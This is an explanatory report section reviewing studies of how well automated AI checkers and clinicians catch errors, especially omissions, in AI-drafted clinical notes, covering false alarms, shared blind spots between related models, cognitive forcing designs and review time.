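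*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the test data, which contain 13,070 statements from hospital courses for 100 patients. Each patient has one hospital course written by a clinician and one written by a model. Three clinicians labelled each statement as supported by the record, not supported or not addressed, and the majority label became the standard.

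Comparing 93.2% with 88.5% makes the checker look better than it is. The 93.2% is the checker's agreement with the clinicians' majority view, which removes many individual mistakes, while the 88.5% is individual clinicians' agreement with one another. Two clinicians who each matched the correct label 94% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree on only about 88% to 89% of statements, so the checker looks about as accurate as one clinician.

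Agreement with clinicians also doesn't measure how many errors a checker catches. The preprint *VeriFact* (2025) reports that the record supported a high share of the AI-written statements. If that share were 95%, a checker that approved every statement would agree with the clinicians 95% of the time and catch no errors.

Automated checkers can do very well when errors are detectable from the report alone. In the Kunming study by Wang and colleagues, the best model, Qwen3, flagged 99% of the radiology reports that contained an error, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained one. On the 300 flawed reports that three radiologists also read, it found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, far more than any of the radiologists. The study counted only errors visible in the text, so the result doesn't extend to errors that only the scan would reveal.

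### Why checkers miss omissions

VeriFact cannot detect omissions, because it checks only the statements in the draft. In their August 2026 study of AI checkers, Fox and colleagues showed that telling a model to look for missing facts doesn't solve the problem.

For each consultation transcript, the team listed the facts it established and corrected a reference note against the list. They then made faulty copies of the notes, removing one fact in 298 copies and adding or altering one in 202. They tested eight versions of a checker, varying whether it checked only that the note was faithful or also that it was complete, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times.

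The first measure was how often a checker rated the faulty copy below the correct note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. The eight versions scored between 79% and 94% for added or altered facts, but only between 50% and 63% for omissions.

A checker in a clinic has to judge a note without a correct copy to compare it with. Two versions instructed to check for completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The instruction had mostly lowered the checkers' threshold for flagging a note, with little improvement in their ability to tell incomplete notes from complete ones. Rewording the prompt and running automated searches for a better one didn't produce a usable checker either.

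Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an added statement gives the model some text to compare with the transcript, while an omission leaves nothing to compare. Detection improved when they turned the search for something missing into a series of searches for something specific:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
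3. For each fact, a model answers whether the note contains it.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

They also tested a method that uses less computation, in which a single prompt tells the model to list the facts and check them itself, with enough space in its output to reason.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | What the flag contains |
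|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary checkers with few false alarms | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

The separate checks cost about 45 cents per note and the single prompt about 5 cents.

Most of the improvement on the paired measure came from asking for a separate answer on each fact, and only about a third came from the list of facts itself. When the team gave an ordinary checker the same kind of list but still asked for one overall score, it did only slightly better. A single missing fact is hard to detect from an average, because complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

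*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) also supports checking facts one by one. Clinicians chose the key facts for each hospital case, and a panel of models checked whether the summary included them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the panel's agreement with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Models may therefore check summaries well when given a good list of facts, but someone has to make that list. In the blinded read proposed earlier, the clinician makes it before opening the draft.

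Even the better methods missed most omissions, especially when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an allergy mentioned in the history but missing from the allergy list. Of 57 such omissions, the separate checks caught none and the single prompt caught four.

Another weakness of the test is that the method that did best resembles the way the team built the notes, since both start from a list of facts in the transcript. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the separate checks and the best ordinary checker disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the separate checks every time. But the physician was an author of the paper, and nobody outside the team has judged the checkers' output.

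### False alarms and shared blind spots

Fox and colleagues then tried the methods on 261 of the commercial scribes' notes from their census. Without adjustment, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of the notes that the census panel had cleared. After the team made it less sensitive, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, respectively.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common omissions are. The census panel verified an omission in 15.4% of notes, or 154 in every 1,000. Before the adjustment, the prompt would flag about 131 of those 154 notes and 374 of the other 846, so about a quarter of its flags would be correct. After the adjustment, it would flag about 50 of the notes with omissions and 44 of the others, so roughly half would be correct. The true shares of correct flags are probably somewhat higher, because the strict panel may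 have cleared some notes that did have omissions.

A clinician who finds that three out of four flags are wrong has good reason to stop opening them, and will then miss the correct ones too. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with AI drafts. Clinicians would probably ignore fewer flags if each one named the missing fact. They could act on "Check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" in a few seconds, whereas a low score would require them to reread the whole note.

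This difference could outweigh the single prompt's higher detection rate. Under the earlier formula's assumptions, clinicians would catch 32% of omissions with the separate checks, about the same as without a checker, and 41% with the single prompt. But if clinicians found the missing fact in only half of the notes that the single prompt correctly flagged, they would catch 28%, fewer than without a checker.

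In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*, Hartsock, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran an AI checker on 638 CT reports, and it flagged 90. Two radiologists reviewed 45 reports, 41 of which the checker had flagged. They agreed that it had correctly identified contradictions in 27 reports and wrongly reported them in five. In another report, the checker mistook a research coordinator's name for the patient's and wrongly flagged a mismatch between the patient's sex and anatomy. The sample included only four unflagged reports, too few to show how many errors the checker missed.

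A checker from the same model family as the drafting tool may also repeat the tool's mistakes, because related models share much of their training. For example, if a patient describes a rash over the telephone and an AI scribe records it as an examination finding, a related model may make the same inference from the transcript and approve the note. As with two human readers, the checker catches fewer errors when it is prone to the same mistakes as the drafting tool.

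In the VeriFact study, Chung and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 to write the AI hospital courses. Their checkers included models based on Llama and others from the Gemma and Qwen families. They published each checker's verdicts, so researchers could compare how often the Llama-based checkers and the others approved unsupported statements.

Choosing a different model family wouldn't remove every shared weakness. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a Gemini model, it correctly ranked 95% to 96% of the pairs with added or altered facts, but only 55% to 68% of the pairs with omissions. Both models would also accept a false statement already in the transcript or chart.

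### Making clinicians answer first or wait

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept a machine's answer. They can help people notice errors for the same reason a blinded read can.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. As a group, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

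Later evidence from physicians is mixed. In the dermatology experiment, answering before seeing the AI's answer made some of them defer less to it but barely changed their accuracy.

For sign-off, the simplest version would be a delay before the clinician can approve a draft. Ten seconds on each of 20 drafts would add just over three minutes to the day. But clinicians who dislike the delay may spend it on something other than reading the draft. The one-line diagnosis proposed earlier requires more thought, though a hurried clinician could type almost anything. There appears to be no published test of either design that counted errors caught in AI drafts.

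### Training, shorter drafts and protected time

Training could help clinicians notice errors by teaching them what to look for. William Small, who led the New York study, told Becker's Hospital Review that users need to know what types of errors AI makes and how convincing it can be. But general training offers limited protection. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given flawed advice. Schroter and colleagues gave some of the BMJ's peer reviewers short training packages, which only slightly increased the number of errors they found.

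Specific examples may work better, as they seemed to in Shen's proofreading experiment. A hospital could show its clinicians errors from its own drafting tool, including omissions.

**Shorter drafts** should help clinicians read the whole text. They would also contain fewer invented statements if the rate per sentence stayed the same. At the 1.47% rate Asgari and colleagues found, a 40-sentence draft would contain an average of 0.6 invented statements, and a 20-sentence draft 0.3. However, the tool might shorten the draft by leaving out something important.

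*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) used a language model to rate 103 summaries. Longer summaries tended to score higher for usefulness but not for factual correctness. This suggests that extra length doesn't make a summary more accurate, but the ratings don't measure how many errors a reader would catch. No published experiment appears to have tested clinicians on long and short drafts containing the same errors.

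**Protected review time** could help with every step, particularly reaching the source, but nobody appears to have tested how many more errors clinicians catch in the same AI drafts when they have more time.

A thorough check can take far longer than most clinics could allow. When Kambhamettu and colleagues asked two physicians to check and correct AI summaries and their links, each summary of about 150 words, written from a source of about 300, typically took 10 to 25 minutes. In the study of five US centres, AI scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time. If a clinician saw 20 patients in those eight hours and spent all 16 minutes on review, each note would get an extra 48 seconds. That may be enough to check a new prescription against the transcript, but not the whole note.
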